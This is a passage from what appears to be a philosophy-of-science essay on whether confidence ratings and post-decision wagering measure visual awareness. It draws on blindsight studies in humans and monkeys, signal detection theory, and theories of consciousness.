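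People might also have bet well on stripes they perceived only unconsciously, which would make premise 3 false. Betting results can't rule this out, and Peters and Lau avoid the question partly through their definition of awareness. They count a person as aware if she can tell a decision about a stimulus from a guess about nothing, so a hunch without any visual experience counts as awareness. The control experiment on visibility is therefore important, because it suggests that the stripes also looked more visible when people could bet on them, which fits premise 3 better than it fits unconscious betting.

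### Confidence and visibility

If confidence depends on conscious perception, it should also largely match people's reports of how clearly they saw the stimulus. In a 2013 study, Michael Zehetleitner and Manuel Rausch asked people to rate both after every trial and found "a considerable association between the two ratings". Michel quotes this phrase, as do Morales and Lau.

Confidence and visibility ratings agree less well for weak stimuli. In 2010, Kristian Sandberg and colleagues compared confidence ratings with the Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" through "brief glimpse" and "almost clear image" to "absolutely clear image". People identified the stimulus correctly 27.9% of the time when they chose the lowest visibility rating and 36.6% of the time when they chose the lowest confidence rating, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The guessing criterion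 treats above-chance accuracy at the lowest rating as unconscious perception, so by this criterion the confidence scale indicates about four times as much of it as the visibility scale.

Michel explains the gap by arguing that people can give a visibility rating for anything they saw. Someone who saw only a flicker would report a brief glimpse but call her answer about the shape a guess. This is plausible, because in other studies people reported brief glimpses while their answers were no better than chance.

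But seeing a flicker without a shape doesn't explain why people who said they were guessing were right 36.6% of the time. On Michel's account, they must have perceived the shape unconsciously while consciously seeing something else. They might instead have had a faint impression of the shape and thought it too poor to mention. Sandberg's percentages fit both explanations. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to ask people separately how clearly they saw the shape.

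The opposite disagreement is a bigger threat to premise 3. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016) note in *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* that in several visual tasks, people feel confident about their answers at levels of stimulation where they would report not seeing the stimulus. In such studies, visibility ratings tend to rise with contrast even when the answer is wrong, whereas confidence follows accuracy more closely, so the two ratings evidently draw on somewhat different evidence. That doesn't prove that the confidence is unconscious, because someone can consciously see enough of the stimulus to judge its tilt and still deny seeing "the stimulus".

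A person's confidence about what she sees in peripheral vision depends on the question she is asked. She may see something move at the edge of her vision but have no idea what it was. Morales and Lau point out that she should then be confident about detecting it and unsure about identifying it. Her experience and her confidence seem to disagree only if the experimenter compares her experience of seeing something with her confidence about what it was.

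In 2014, Qi Li, Zachary Hill and Biyu He recorded magnetic signals from people's brains while they judged a tilted patch, said whether they had seen it, and rated their confidence. Activity related to awareness was widespread and peaked between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds after the patch disappeared, while activity related to confidence peaked at about 0.5 seconds and soon faded. Rosenthal takes this as a sign that awareness and confidence involve different psychological processes.

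Morales and Lau reply that participants rated their confidence about whether they had seen the patch, whereas most experiments ask for confidence in a judgment like the one about its tilt. Someone certain that she saw nothing would therefore give a high rating. Accuracy also differed between seen and unseen trials, so some of the activity that seemed to reflect awareness may have reflected stronger evidence. Both criticisms are fair, and we can learn little from the experiment about whether ordinary confidence depends on awareness.

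Confidence can also distort studies of awareness. People are usually more confident when they report a stimulus than when they report nothing, so a brain region that seems to signal awareness may be signalling confidence. In 2022, Matan Mazor, Nadine Dijkstra and Stephen Fleming analysed brain scans from trials selected so that confidence was equally high for "present" and "absent" answers. This selection markedly changed the apparent signs of visibility in the prefrontal cortex. Some of the overlap between awareness and confidence in earlier scans may therefore have arisen because researchers did not separate the two.

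### More confidence without more accuracy

Matching accuracy doesn't remove every difference that can affect confidence. In a 2015 experiment by Ai Koizumi and colleagues, people saw overlapping left-tilted and right-tilted stripes and judged which had the higher contrast. Raising the contrast of both made people more confident, even though the experimenters had matched accuracy. More than 50 studies of perception have found a way to raise confidence without raising accuracy, according to *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev, 2026).

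Many researchers attribute Koizumi's result to a positive evidence bias, in which people compare the evidence for both answers when choosing, but base their confidence only or mostly on the evidence for the answer they chose. Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman (2012), in *The construction of confidence in a perceptual decision*, found this bias by tracking how small random changes in a stimulus affected choices and confidence. Changes in the evidence for either answer affected people's choices, but their confidence depended mostly on the evidence for the chosen answer.

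Rahnev doubts that this is the right explanation. His review describes a simulation in which an observer decides which of two circles contains more dots, and compares an observer who looks only at the winning side with one who looks at the difference between the sides:

| Dots in the circles | Accuracy | High confidence, using only the winning side | High confidence, using the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
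| 100 and 80 | 83% | 27% | 64% |
| 100 and 99 | 52% | 43% | 48% |

An observer who ignored the losing side would be more confident when the circles were nearly impossible to tell apart, whereas real people are less confident. In a comparison of 13 models of confidence, the positive evidence model ranked 12th and 11th in two experiments, but second in a third, where higher contrast made people more confident even in their errors. A milder version, in which people give extra weight to the winning side, would avoid the false prediction about the circles, but Rahnev knows of at least one study that didn't support it either.

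He discusses another possible explanation, called variance neglect. Suppose the evidence averages 0.5 above the criterion for one stimulus and 0.5 below it for the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so that d′ is 1 and a person is right 69% of the time. If a change to the stimuli doubles both the averages and the standard deviation, d′ and accuracy stay the same. But if she still reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than 1.5 from the criterion, she will do so on 51% of trials instead of 18%. She does this because she hasn't noticed that her evidence has become noisier, not because she ignores evidence for the option she rejected.

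These explanations leave open whether people's experience changes along with their confidence. Two high-contrast patterns may well look more vivid than two faint ones. If so, higher confidence could come from a difference in experience that isn't reflected in accuracy. Michel says researchers don't yet know whether the bias affects perception or a later judgment about it. A 2025 collaboration between researchers with opposing views concluded that attention makes stimuli more visible than its effect on accuracy would suggest, but Rahnev notes that it didn't examine confidence.

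Other ways of raising confidence are unlikely to change what people see. In experiments that Rahnev describes, people became more confident after an easy trial on a completely different task, or after false feedback that they had done better than others in training. Practice can also separate skill from confidence. In *Skilled but Unaware of It*, Ge, Cheng and Chen (2025) trained people to judge motion and describe a dissociation between their decisions and their confidence. This dissociation needn't mean that people saw the motion any less consciously, because a person can improve at a task without learning how much she has improved.

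Higher average confidence at matched accuracy is therefore poor evidence of greater awareness. The GY experiment doesn't depend on that comparison. The experimenters had to use higher contrast on GY's blind side to match his accuracy between the two sides. If contrast affected his confidence as it usually affects other people's, the higher contrast should have made him more willing to bet on his answers for that side. It wouldn't explain why those bets were worse at separating his right answers from his wrong ones.

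## Whether a measure of self-monitoring can be a measure of experience

Most of the evidence for premise 3 compares people's confidence with their reports of what they saw. More experiments of this kind could show that confidence and reports agree closely, but not that either tracks experience. Bets seem less likely than reports to track it, because a bet concerns whether the person's answer was right rather than what she saw.

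### Seth's objection

Persaud and his colleagues claimed in 2007 that their method "measures awareness directly". Anil Seth replied in a 2008 note, *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness*, that a bet expresses a judgment about one's own decision, that such a judgment is different from a sensory experience, and that no behaviour measures experience directly.

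A bet concerns the decision. When GY bet £1 on his answer that a patch of stripes was there, he won if the answer was right and lost if it was wrong, regardless of how the patch had looked to him.

Judgment and experience also plausibly differ. *Measuring consciousness* (Seth, Dienes and colleagues, 2008) distinguishes primary consciousness, the experienced scene, from awareness of being in a mental state. Someone absorbed in a film sees the screen without judging how well she sees it, so the lack of a judgment doesn't prove the lack of an experience. But a judgment could still be good evidence of an experience, even if the two are different.

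Seth's reason for the last part, as Persaud quotes it, is that "conscious content is ontologically subjective", meaning that it exists only for the person who has it. Seth and colleagues add the more practical reason that a person must decide how strong the evidence has to be before she presses a button. A dislike of risk can change that criterion, and therefore her response, without changing her experience.

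Both reasons apply to verbal reports too. Saying "I saw it" is a behaviour, and people differ in how much they need to see before they say it. Seth accepts this, writing that "no behavioral measure, subjective or objective, is up to the job". His objection therefore implies that no behavioural method measures consciousness directly, but it leaves open whether bets are a good indirect measure.

Wagers involve one more step between experience and response than reports do. A person who says "I saw a square" may misdescribe her experience, while a person who bets may also misjudge how her experience bears on her answer, or stake too much or too little for her confidence. According to Jimenez and colleagues, the higher-order theorist David Rosenthal shares Seth's objection and regards wagering as an indirect measure, much like an ordinary confidence rating.

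Persaud and his colleagues titled their reply to Seth "experiments show what post-decision wagering measures". Experiments can show that people bet well when they report seeing something and badly when they don't. We can conclude that bets measure experience only if we also trust the reports.

### What an indirect measure needs from theory

Thermometers also measure temperature indirectly, by the height of a column of mercury. People first trusted them because their readings roughly agreed with sensations of hot and cold, and later trusted them more than the sensations. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but a thermometer shows that its temperature hardly changes. Seth and colleagues, who cite Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, expect measures and theories of consciousness to correct each other in the same way.

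A measure of self-monitoring can measure experience only if a theory explains why the measured behaviour should vary with experience. Seth and colleagues describe three kinds of theory, which disagree about whether the blindsight patient GY saw consciously. According to the simplest, a person is conscious of anything she can deliberately tell apart, so GY consciously saw the faint patches that he detected 70% of the time. According to integration theories, information is conscious when many mental processes can use it. Blindsight patients don't spontaneously use what they detect to act or reason, which suggests that they detect it unconsciously. According to higher-order theories, consciousness requires awareness of one's own mental state, so GY's denial that he saw anything suggests that he wasn't conscious of the patches.

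Some theories favour accuracy as the measure, others deliberate control over the use of information, and others reports and confidence. These measures can conflict. People who had learned two artificial grammars could choose which one to apply while claiming to guess, so their knowledge was conscious by the test of control but unconscious by the test of confidence. The reverse happens when someone has to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. She can say what the word is but can't stop it from slowing her down.

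Even if a theory supports using confidence to measure consciousness, researchers need to specify what the person is confident about. English speakers know at once that "the cat sat on the mat" is grammatical, often without being able to state the rules that make it so. Seth and colleagues use "judgment knowledge" for knowing that the sentence is grammatical and "structural knowledge" for knowing the rules. Confidence in the answer tests only whether the judgment knowledge is conscious, so a volunteer in a grammar experiment could bet high on every correct answer and low on every wrong one without any conscious knowledge of the rules.

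No theory of consciousness has yet prevailed, so researchers can't use one to settle which measure to trust. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a review that found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness. They also cite a survey in which only 15% of experiments ended up challenging a theory, and only 7% set out to test more than one.

### Rosenthal's case for asking people what they saw

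In *Consciousness and confidence*, Rosenthal (2019) argues that confidence is a less reliable test of consciousness than a direct report. He thinks theory connects consciousness to report but not to confidence. On his higher-order theory, "I see a red patch" expresses the thought that makes a person's seeing conscious. "I'm probably right that the patch was red" expresses a different thought, which she could have because someone told her the answer.

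Rosenthal also argues that the low end of a confidence scale is no easier to use than the low end of an awareness scale. For a confidence scale to identify unconscious perception, people would have to distinguish no confidence from very slight confidence. He doubts that they can do this any better than they can distinguish no awareness from minimal awareness.

Morales and Lau reply that confidence at least has a clear definition. The lowest rating can mean "no better than a coin flip", whereas people may disagree about what counts as seeing nothing, since even someone with her eyes shut might say that she sees darkness. Experimenters can also check confidence against accuracy and train people to rate it better. These advantages make confidence a better measure of whether people know they are right, but they help to measure experience only if that knowledge and experience go together. Rosenthal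 gives examples in which they seem not to.

One objection to using confidence as a measure of experience is that a person can see something move in her peripheral vision without being confident of what it was. Morales and Lau reply that her confidence can be high for detection (whether anything was there) and low for discrimination (what it was). If she is 95% sure that something moved but only 55% sure that it was a cat, both figures fit her experience.

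The reply succeeds against this example, but it doesn't show that confidence in detection is a good guide to peripheral experience. People are more ready to report things in the periphery, including things that aren't there. When they report something that isn't there, they might be experiencing something or merely be quick to say yes. Researchers also disagree about whether people are too confident about what they see in the periphery. Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi (2025) note that many studies have found biased confidence, while Rahnev's 2026 review describes some studies that found overconfidence, some that found underconfidence and some that found neither.

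Rosenthal's other example is blindsight patients who feel a change on their blind side without seeing it. Philosophers call this type 2 blindsight, a term unrelated to type 2 judgments. Rosenthal holds that the feeling is only a thought, which would mean these patients have confidence without conscious perception. Morales and Lau suggest that it is a conscious but non-visual experience, in which case confidence may still track consciousness.

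If any conscious feeling counts, as that defence allows, confidence can hardly fail to follow consciousness, because being confident may itself feel like something. An experimenter who wants to know whether a patient *saw* the target would still get the wrong answer. The defence works better if the patients do see, but very poorly. Phillips argues for this view of blindsight in general in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*. Michel and Lau reply in *Comment on Phillips (2020)* that it may not fit several key findings taken together.

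Morales and Lau concede that, in a simpler case, people can be confident without seeing anything. A volunteer who knows that 70% of the stimuli are As could close her eyes, answer "A" every time and be fairly confident. Morales and Lau recommend visibility reports wherever experimenters can't rule out such knowledge.

This problem is less damaging if experimenters measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The volunteer with her eyes closed is 70% confident every time, so her confidence doesn't separate them. The problem gets much worse if a sound before each trial tells her which stimulus to expect, and this hint is right 90% of the time on half the trials and 60% of the time on the rest. She knows which kind of hint she is getting, and follows it with her eyes closed.

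Suppose a woman answers without seeing the stimuli, following hints that are right 90% of the time on half the trials and 60% of the time on the rest. She will be right 75% of the time. If she reports high confidence only after the better hints, she will do so for 60% of her right answers and 20% of her wrong ones, which makes the area under her type 2 curve 0.70. A perfect self-judge who saw the stimuli and was right equally often would score about 0.71. So a person can get a nearly perfect score just by knowing how reliable the hints are. Experimenters have to remove such hints before they can interpret a good score as evidence of perception, let alone conscious perception.

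### Valid and accurate measures

*Deflating inflation* (Abid, 2019) also questions the connection between metacognition and visual experience. Michel answers the argument that either can occur without the other by pointing out that the same is true of high temperatures and sensations of heat. A person with a fever can shiver in a warm room, yet her sense of hot and cold is good enough for most purposes. The important questions are how often metacognition and experience occur separately, and whether experimenters can tell when they do.

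This is why he distinguishes validity, which is whether a measure captures the intended thing at all, from accuracy, which is how close it comes to the true value. A thermometer that reads too high is an inaccurate measure of temperature, but even an accurate thermometer is not a valid measure of Malawi's economic output.

Michel's four conditions describe a world in which confidence would be both valid and accurate:

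- **Consciousness-selectivity:** unconscious sensory activity makes people judge their decisions less efficiently.
- **Optimal metacognition:** people judge decisions based on conscious sensory activity as well as possible.
- **No overflow:** all conscious sensory activity is available for judging decisions.
- **No hallucination:** the sensory activity behind false alarms isn't conscious.

If metacognition missed only unconscious information, any evidence that affected a decision but not the confidence in it would have been perceived unconsciously.

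If all four conditions held for the earlier volunteer with a d′ of 1.5 and an M-ratio of 0.7, conscious perception would account for 70% of her sensitivity. This doesn't mean that she saw the stimulus on 70% of trials. With only the conscious part of her sensitivity, she would be right about 70% of the time, and the unconscious part would raise that to 77%.

When a condition fails, the same calculation gives the wrong answer:

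| Condition that fails | What may be happening | What the M-ratio wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness-selectivity | Confidence uses unconscious information just as well | With a ratio of 1, that she saw everything she answered about, when she may have seen nothing |
| Optimal metacognition | She saw everything she answered about but judged her answers carelessly | That some of her perception was unconscious |
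| No overflow | An experience guided her answer but wasn't available to her confidence | That the experience didn't occur |
| No hallucination | She vividly saw things that weren't there and was confident in her errors | That she had less conscious perception, not false experiences |

Michel accepts that people don't meet the conditions of optimal metacognition and no hallucination. Confidence contains random noise that the decision doesn't. Reducing the noise in the sensory evidence therefore helps the decision more than it helps confidence, because the extra noise in confidence remains. An experiment by Ji Won Bang and colleagues in 2019 confirmed that metacognitive efficiency falls when sensory noise is reduced. If the M-ratio, which measures this efficiency, were a simple gauge of awareness, this would mean that people became less aware of stimuli as their evidence became less noisy.

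Unconscious perception should mainly produce low confidence in right answers, while hallucinations should produce high confidence in wrong ones. In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues found that magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex lowered metacognitive efficiency, mainly by making people less confident in right answers. They therefore favoured reduced visibility as the explanation. But greater caution can also lower confidence in right answers, so this pattern helps to rule out hallucinations but doesn't establish unconscious perception.

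The M-ratio can also miss a change in experience. When two discs cross on a screen, they can seem either to pass through each other or to bounce, and people are more likely to see a bounce if a sound plays as the discs meet. In signal detection theory, such an effect can appear as a shift in the criterion with no change in sensitivity. Michel warns against assuming that such shifts change only what people report.

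He recommends removing the other causes of poor self-judgment, making them equal in the conditions being compared, or showing that they are too small to matter. A measure is then accurate enough if a better one would have led to the same conclusion. Galileo's telescope was poor by modern standards, but a better one would also have shown him craters on the moon. We know this because astronomers later built better telescopes. Nobody has a better instrument for consciousness, so researchers can't check today's results in the same way.

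Validity depends only on consciousness-selectivity, which Michel supports with an argument about brain regions as well as the experiments on seen and unseen stimuli. He argues that similar parts of the prefrontal cortex produce visibility ratings and confidence ratings. Because visibility ratings must respond differently to conscious and unconscious activity, he concludes that the system that produces confidence probably does too. This gives some support, but overlapping brain regions can use different information. The same regions could base a visibility rating on what the person saw and a confidence rating on both what the person saw and a hunch.

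Michel thinks hunches have little effect in most people. He argues that if they were powerful, meta-d′ would equal or exceed d′ much more often than it does. But an M-ratio below 1 shows only that the losses outweigh the gains. If conscious perception alone gave the volunteer an M-ratio of 0.5, and hunches added 0.2, she would score 0.7, which is still below 1.

### How theories of consciousness change the verdict

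Seth and colleagues say that unqualified trust in confidence or bets presupposes a higher-order theory, on which awareness of one's own mental state is part of every conscious experience. If such a theory is true, it is less of a problem that a bet measures self-monitoring. But Rosenthal holds a higher-order theory and still rejects confidence as a measure, because the thought that makes seeing conscious isn't a thought about being right. Michel takes this as evidence that one can use confidence without assuming a higher-order theory. His view is compatible with Seth's, because one needs the theory only to treat confidence as part of awareness. Treating it as a symptom of awareness requires only evidence that the two occur together.

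Morales and Lau try to explain why self-monitoring and experience would go together by adapting Rosenthal's idea of a quality space. In this space, two perceptions lie close together if the person finds them hard to tell apart. A briefly flashed 5 is close to a 3 and far from a 1. Suppose d′ is 1 for telling 5 from 3, and 3 for telling 5 from 1. A person who answers "5" is right about 69% of the time if the alternative was 3, and 93% if it was 1. To adjust her confidence properly, she has to know those distances.

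Morales and Lau suggest that conscious seeing partly consists in grasping similarities. To see a 5 consciously is to be aware of it as rather like a 3 and very unlike a 1, and this awareness would help a person judge whether her answer is right. Rosenthal thinks that the thoughts involved in conscious seeing represent such similarities only roughly. Morales and Lau also grant that a person could use other strategies, and that on their account consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for metacognition. Their account would explain why people's confidence matches their accuracy better when they consciously see something, without implying that well-matched confidence requires conscious seeing.

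A similar result follows from the global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including those for reasoning, planning and speech. Shea and Frith, in *The Global Workspace Needs Metacognition* (2019), propose that everything in the workspace comes with a measure of confidence. For example, someone deciding whether to shake hands has to combine a judgment about whether she can reach the other person with a guess about whether he expects a handshake. These come from very different systems, and she can weigh them properly only if she has some indication of how reliable each is.

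Their proposal doesn't require a thought about seeing. In their example, "John is uncertain" describes John's state of mind without saying what he is uncertain about, whereas "John is sure that Tehran is the capital of Iran" includes what he believes. Higher-order thought theories require a representation that includes this content, but a confidence tag in the workspace can leave it out.

If Shea and Frith are right, a complete lack of usable confidence would be evidence that information never reached the workspace, as Persaud and his colleagues assumed in GY's case. Usable confidence would be much weaker evidence that the information did reach it, because Shea and Frith accept that some metacognition isn't conscious. They give the example of combining sight and touch. Suppose a box looks 10 centimetres wide and feels 12 centimetres wide, and touch has twice as much noise as sight. The best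 estimate gives sight four times the weight of touch and puts the width at 10.4 centimetres. People's brains make these adjustments automatically, so the brain can use a signal's reliability without conscious thought.

Their argument is also that tracking the reliability of information would be useful, and they acknowledge that a system could reason without doing so, only less well. By "conscious" they mean available to the workspace, which is what Block calls access consciousness. Someone who thinks phenomenal consciousness is something more can accept their whole proposal and still deny that confidence measures experience.

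In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, Block argues that access doesn't capture all of experience, drawing on experiments of a kind that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly flashed three rows of four letters, and people could name only about four of the twelve. But when a tone just after the letters disappeared indicated which row to read, they could name about three of the four letters in any row, so they must have briefly retained most of the letters. Block concludes that people consciously experience more of such a scene than they can report or think about.

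Ian Phillips offers another explanation in *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011). Later events can affect how people experience earlier ones, so the tone may have changed which letters they experienced clearly. If so, people need not have had a rich experience of all twelve letters before the tone. Sperling's results fit both accounts, because he could only test what people had seen by asking them after the tone.

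Even if Block is right, experiences like these wouldn't necessarily lower the M-ratio, because letters that a person can't name reduce her accuracy as well as her confidence. An experience would mislead an experimenter who uses the M-ratio only if the person could use it to answer but not to judge her answer. Michel makes the related point that overflow would be a problem for every measure, including accuracy and visibility reports.

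He also argues that experience without access can't be common, since everyday life depends on knowing what people don't experience. An engineer has to know that people don't see a computer screen flicker at 60 hertz, and an optometrist has to know that a patient can't see anything on her left. But the engineer would succeed just as well if people had a faint experience of flicker that they could never notice, report or be bothered by. The success of these practices is therefore a reason to trust people's reports as a guide to experience they can access, but Block's claim is about experience without access.

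Michel allows that experience without access may occur when people aren't paying attention, and advises against relying on their reports in those cases. For someone who accepts Block's view more generally, confidence that tracks accuracy poorly can show that a person couldn't use her experience to judge her answer, but not that she had no experience. Confidence that tracks accuracy well could still be evidence of experience, because Block's argument doesn't concern access without experience.

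## Carrying the inference from people to animals

Researchers can check whether good bets accompany reported experience in people, but not in monkeys or rats, which can't say what they saw. Premise 4, which extends the link between confidence and awareness from people to animals, therefore depends on an argument from analogy. In people, confidence that tracks accuracy tends to accompany awareness. Rhesus monkeys also have confidence that tracks accuracy, and their eyes and visual cortex are much like ours. By this analogy, such confidence probably accompanies awareness in monkeys too.

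The strength of this argument depends on whether the two species produce the behaviour in the same way. A child who adds correctly usually understands numbers, but a pocket calculator adds correctly without understanding them. The analogy is stronger if monkeys and people use similar processes to bet well, and if the same brain damage impairs their betting in the same way. It is weaker if the monkey needed thousands of rewarded trials to learn what a person does after one sentence of instruction. It is also weaker for rats than for monkeys, because rats are more distantly related to us and their frontal cortex is less like ours. Testing more people doesn't help much, since they all belong to the one species in which we can check whether good betting goes with consciousness.

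It also matters what the analogy is meant to establish. An experimenter who assumes that monkeys are aware of some things may ask whether a monkey was aware of a particular light. It is much harder to answer a sceptic who asks whether monkeys are aware of anything at all.

### Monkeys that class a light as a blank

In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig published the best-known attempt to find out what monkeys see. They tested three macaques whose left primary visual cortex had been surgically removed. In people, this damage causes blindsight in the right half of the visual field.

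Shea and Heyes (2009) describe the two tasks in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*. In one, a light flashed on a touchscreen and the monkeys got food for touching the place where it had appeared. If the lights were strong enough, the monkeys located them with almost 100% accuracy, even on the affected side.

In the other task, half the trials at first had a light on the normal side, which the monkey had to touch. The other half were blank, and the monkey had to touch a box that was always on the screen. Once the monkeys had learned this, Cowey and Stoerig put a light on the affected side in 5% of trials and rewarded the monkey whether it touched the light or the box. A monkey without brain damage consistently touched the light. The monkeys with brain damage touched the box on 92% to 98% of these trials, as they had learned to do when there was no light.

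In a follow-up, *Visual Detection in Monkeys with Blindsight* (1997), Cowey and Stoerig also presented lights in pairs. When one light in a pair was on the affected side, two of the three monkeys consistently responded as if only the other had appeared.

Cowey and Stoerig's finding is better evidence about awareness than opting out is. A monkey that declines a hard trial would often have got it wrong, so poor information explains both the refusal and the errors, and the refusal gives no separate evidence about awareness. Cowey and Stoerig's monkeys had enough information to find the light nearly every time, yet they treated it as absent. Blindsight patients similarly point to a stimulus correctly but deny seeing it. When Stoerig and Cowey later gave patients the same task, the result was similar, and the patients could also say that they had seen nothing, which links the pattern to experience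 at least in humans.

Shea and Heyes accept the parallel but point out that it assumes undamaged monkeys see consciously, which the experiment doesn't test. If that assumption is right, monkeys with this damage have blindsight.

Rosenthal (2025), in *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness*, infers that the monkeys consciously saw lights on their normal side. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that an animal's button presses may be conditioned responses to unconscious states. Rosenthal replies that this objection doesn't apply because touching the box is a test for *unconscious* seeing. The monkeys never touched the box when the light was on their normal side, so the test was negative for those lights.

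But a failed test for unconscious seeing points to conscious seeing only if touching the box means "I saw nothing" to the monkey. It may not, because the monkey was trained with rewards to touch the box. A robot with a loose wire might steer towards lights on its right while logging them as blanks, and nobody would conclude that it consciously saw the lights on its left. If monkeys are aware of any lights, the experiment is good evidence about which ones, but it is much weaker evidence that they are aware of any.

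### Caution, attention and a better test

Signal detection theory offers a less interesting explanation of the 1995 result. Suppose a light can appear in one of two places, and d′ is 2 at each. A monkey that has to choose between them picks the place with the stronger evidence and is right 92% of the time. In the task with blanks, it has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to count as a light. If its criterion is 3.5 standard deviations above the average for a blank, it will class 93% of the lights as blanks. So a cautious monkey could locate lights very well and still touch the box nearly every time, even though it has the same evidence in both tasks.

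The monkeys had reasons to be cautious. They had learned the task with lights on their normal side, which presumably produced much stronger evidence. They also got their reward on the crucial trials whatever they touched, so they had no incentive to lower their criterion. Phillips uses signal detection theory in a similar way to argue that people with blindsight see consciously but poorly. If that is right, the monkeys' behaviour may match the patients' perfectly without showing unconscious vision in either.

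*Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys* (Yoshida and Isa, 2015) lists further problems. The box was on the screen in only one of the tasks, and monkeys with this damage are strongly drawn to conspicuous things on their normal side. The tasks were several months apart. Cowey and Stoerig also had not checked whether faint lights on the normal side would produce the same pattern.

Yoshida and Isa removed the left primary visual cortex of two Japanese macaques and gave them two tasks in the same session, using identical lights. In the forced-choice task, a light appeared in one of two places, and the monkey had to look where it had appeared. In the yes-no task, only some trials had a light, and the monkey had to look at it or, if there was none, keep its eyes still. For comparison, they showed faint lights on the normal side of the monkeys' visual field.

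A monkey that locates 94% of lights when it has to choose probably detects about 88% of them, because it will guess half of the remaining 12% correctly. If it detects lights equally well in the yes-no task, it should look at about 88% of them.

| Monkey and lights | Correct in forced choice | Expected in yes-no task | Correct in yes-no task |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, affected side | 94% | 88% | 51% |
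| A, affected side | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| T, faint lights on normal side | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| A, faint lights on normal side | 91% | 82% | 84% |

Both monkeys missed far more lights than expected on the affected side, but did about as well as expected with faint lights on the normal side. The comparison is especially useful for monkey A, because its forced-choice accuracy was almost the same on both sides.

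To separate the monkeys' caution from their sensitivity to the light, Yoshida and Isa varied how often it appeared, which made the monkeys more or less willing to look. They then calculated sensitivity from the hits and false alarms. On the affected side, sensitivity was still lower in the yes-no task than in the forced-choice task, while on the normal side it did not differ between tasks. The monkeys also leaned towards "yes" on the affected side, though the evidence was clear in only one of them. Caution therefore can't explain their misses on that side.

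Yoshida and Isa found that sensitivity in the yes-no task was above zero, so the monkeys detected some of the lights. The patient GY shows the same combination of good forced-choice performance and weaker but real detection. Unlike the monkeys, GY leans towards "no", but that bias disappeared when he could answer "guess" instead. The "guess" option makes his task more like the monkeys' task, because they were trying to get juice and had no reason to describe what they saw.

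*Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) sets out another objection, which the philosophers Christopher Mole and Sean Kelly raised in 2006. "Touch the light, or the box if there is no light" is harder to remember than "touch the light". Keeping the harder rule in mind may have narrowed the monkeys' attention in the second task, so that they overlooked lights on the affected side of the kind they had consciously seen in the first. People engrossed in a task can miss something as obvious as a person in a gorilla suit.

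Allen-Hermanson agrees that this undermines the 1995 conclusion but finds the explanation unlikely, because damage to visual cortex is an odd cause of a working memory problem. Yoshida and Isa's experiment also makes that explanation less likely. They showed lights on the affected side in separate blocks, so the monkeys had no reason to attend to the other side, and the harder rule caused no comparable loss with faint lights on the normal side.

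In the better test, the monkeys were still better at locating targets than at detecting them, and neither caution nor faint evidence explains the gap well. As with GY, the gap could still arise because signals reach the system that aims the eyes more easily than the one that decides whether anything appeared. Yoshida and Isa suspect that the monkeys lacked confidence in what they saw on the affected side, and say that direct proof would require adding a confidence judgment to the task. If the monkeys bet worse on that side when accuracy was equal, as GY did, they would match people on the measure that premise 3 concerns.

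### Memory monitoring that carries over to new tasks

Shea and Heyes propose another way to strengthen the analogy. They think researchers should work out what mechanism people use when they do a task consciously, describe it without mentioning consciousness, and look for it in animals. In their view, finding an animal behaving like a conscious person "has little forensic merit", because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

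Shea and Heyes discuss Hampton's experiment, in which monkeys chose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. They accept that one monkey probably had an internal state that tracked whether it remembered the picture it had been shown. They count this state as a representation of the monkey's own memory, since the monkey makes a mistake if it takes the test when the memory has gone. But computers also keep track of their own memory, so such a representation is poor evidence of consciousness by itself.

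Someone who consciously remembers a picture can use that fact in many ways, such as describing the picture, deciding whether to bet on her memory, or looking for a different picture. Shea and Heyes therefore also require that the animal's representation of its memory arise in a variety of situations and be available to control a range of actions. They call this condition C and would test it by seeing whether the animal's skill transfers.

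An experimenter could train a monkey with long and short delays, then keep the delay short and vary how long the picture is on the screen. If the monkey responds to the strength of its memory, it should decline more tests after brief pictures. The experimenter would reward these new trials regardless of the answer, so that the monkey couldn't learn from them that brief pictures lead to failure. The monkey might already know this from everyday life, so Shea and Heyes also suggest weakening the memory directly with drugs or electrical stimulation. To check whether the monkey can use the same information for other actions, the experimenter could replace the symbols with levers, or reward the monkey for choosing the picture it had *not* seen.

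Monkeys have passed some tests of this kind. One monkey still declined tests appropriately when magnetic pulses disrupted its memory, and Kornell's monkeys, which had learned to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, also did so in memory tasks. Shea and Heyes find the betting less convincing, because a monkey that has just answered can use how quickly it responded as a cue.

Transfer is good evidence that an animal relies on a general estimate of being right rather than on learned habits, which supports premise 2. It supports premise 4 only if condition C accompanies consciousness in people, which is less certain. Shea and Heyes derived the condition by reflecting on their own experience, and they say that experimenters still need to find out whether people meet it only when they report a conscious memory. They also wonder whether flexible use of information would be good evidence of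 consciousness without any monitoring. If so, the evidence for consciousness would be no stronger in monkeys that judge their memories than in monkeys that use their memories flexibly in other ways.

*Metacognition in Humans and Animals* is more cautious and finds that nothing animals have done in these tests so far requires consciousness. Kornell notes that a person asked for a passing stranger's name can say "I don't know" at once, without feeling uncertain or thinking about their memory. A monkey might decline a test in the same way.

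Kornell disagrees with Shea and Heyes less than it seems. Kornell's conclusion means that these abilities can't prove consciousness, but they could still be evidence of it, as a wet pavement is some evidence of rain even though someone may have washed it. Shea and Heyes are looking for such evidence, and whether they have found any depends on how often the same abilities would occur without consciousness.

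### Weak signals mistaken for a lack of consciousness

Researchers usually try to determine whether an animal is conscious by first comparing how people perform with stimuli they see and stimuli they don't. If people can do a task only when they see the stimulus, researchers conclude that the task requires consciousness, and count an animal that can do it as probably conscious.

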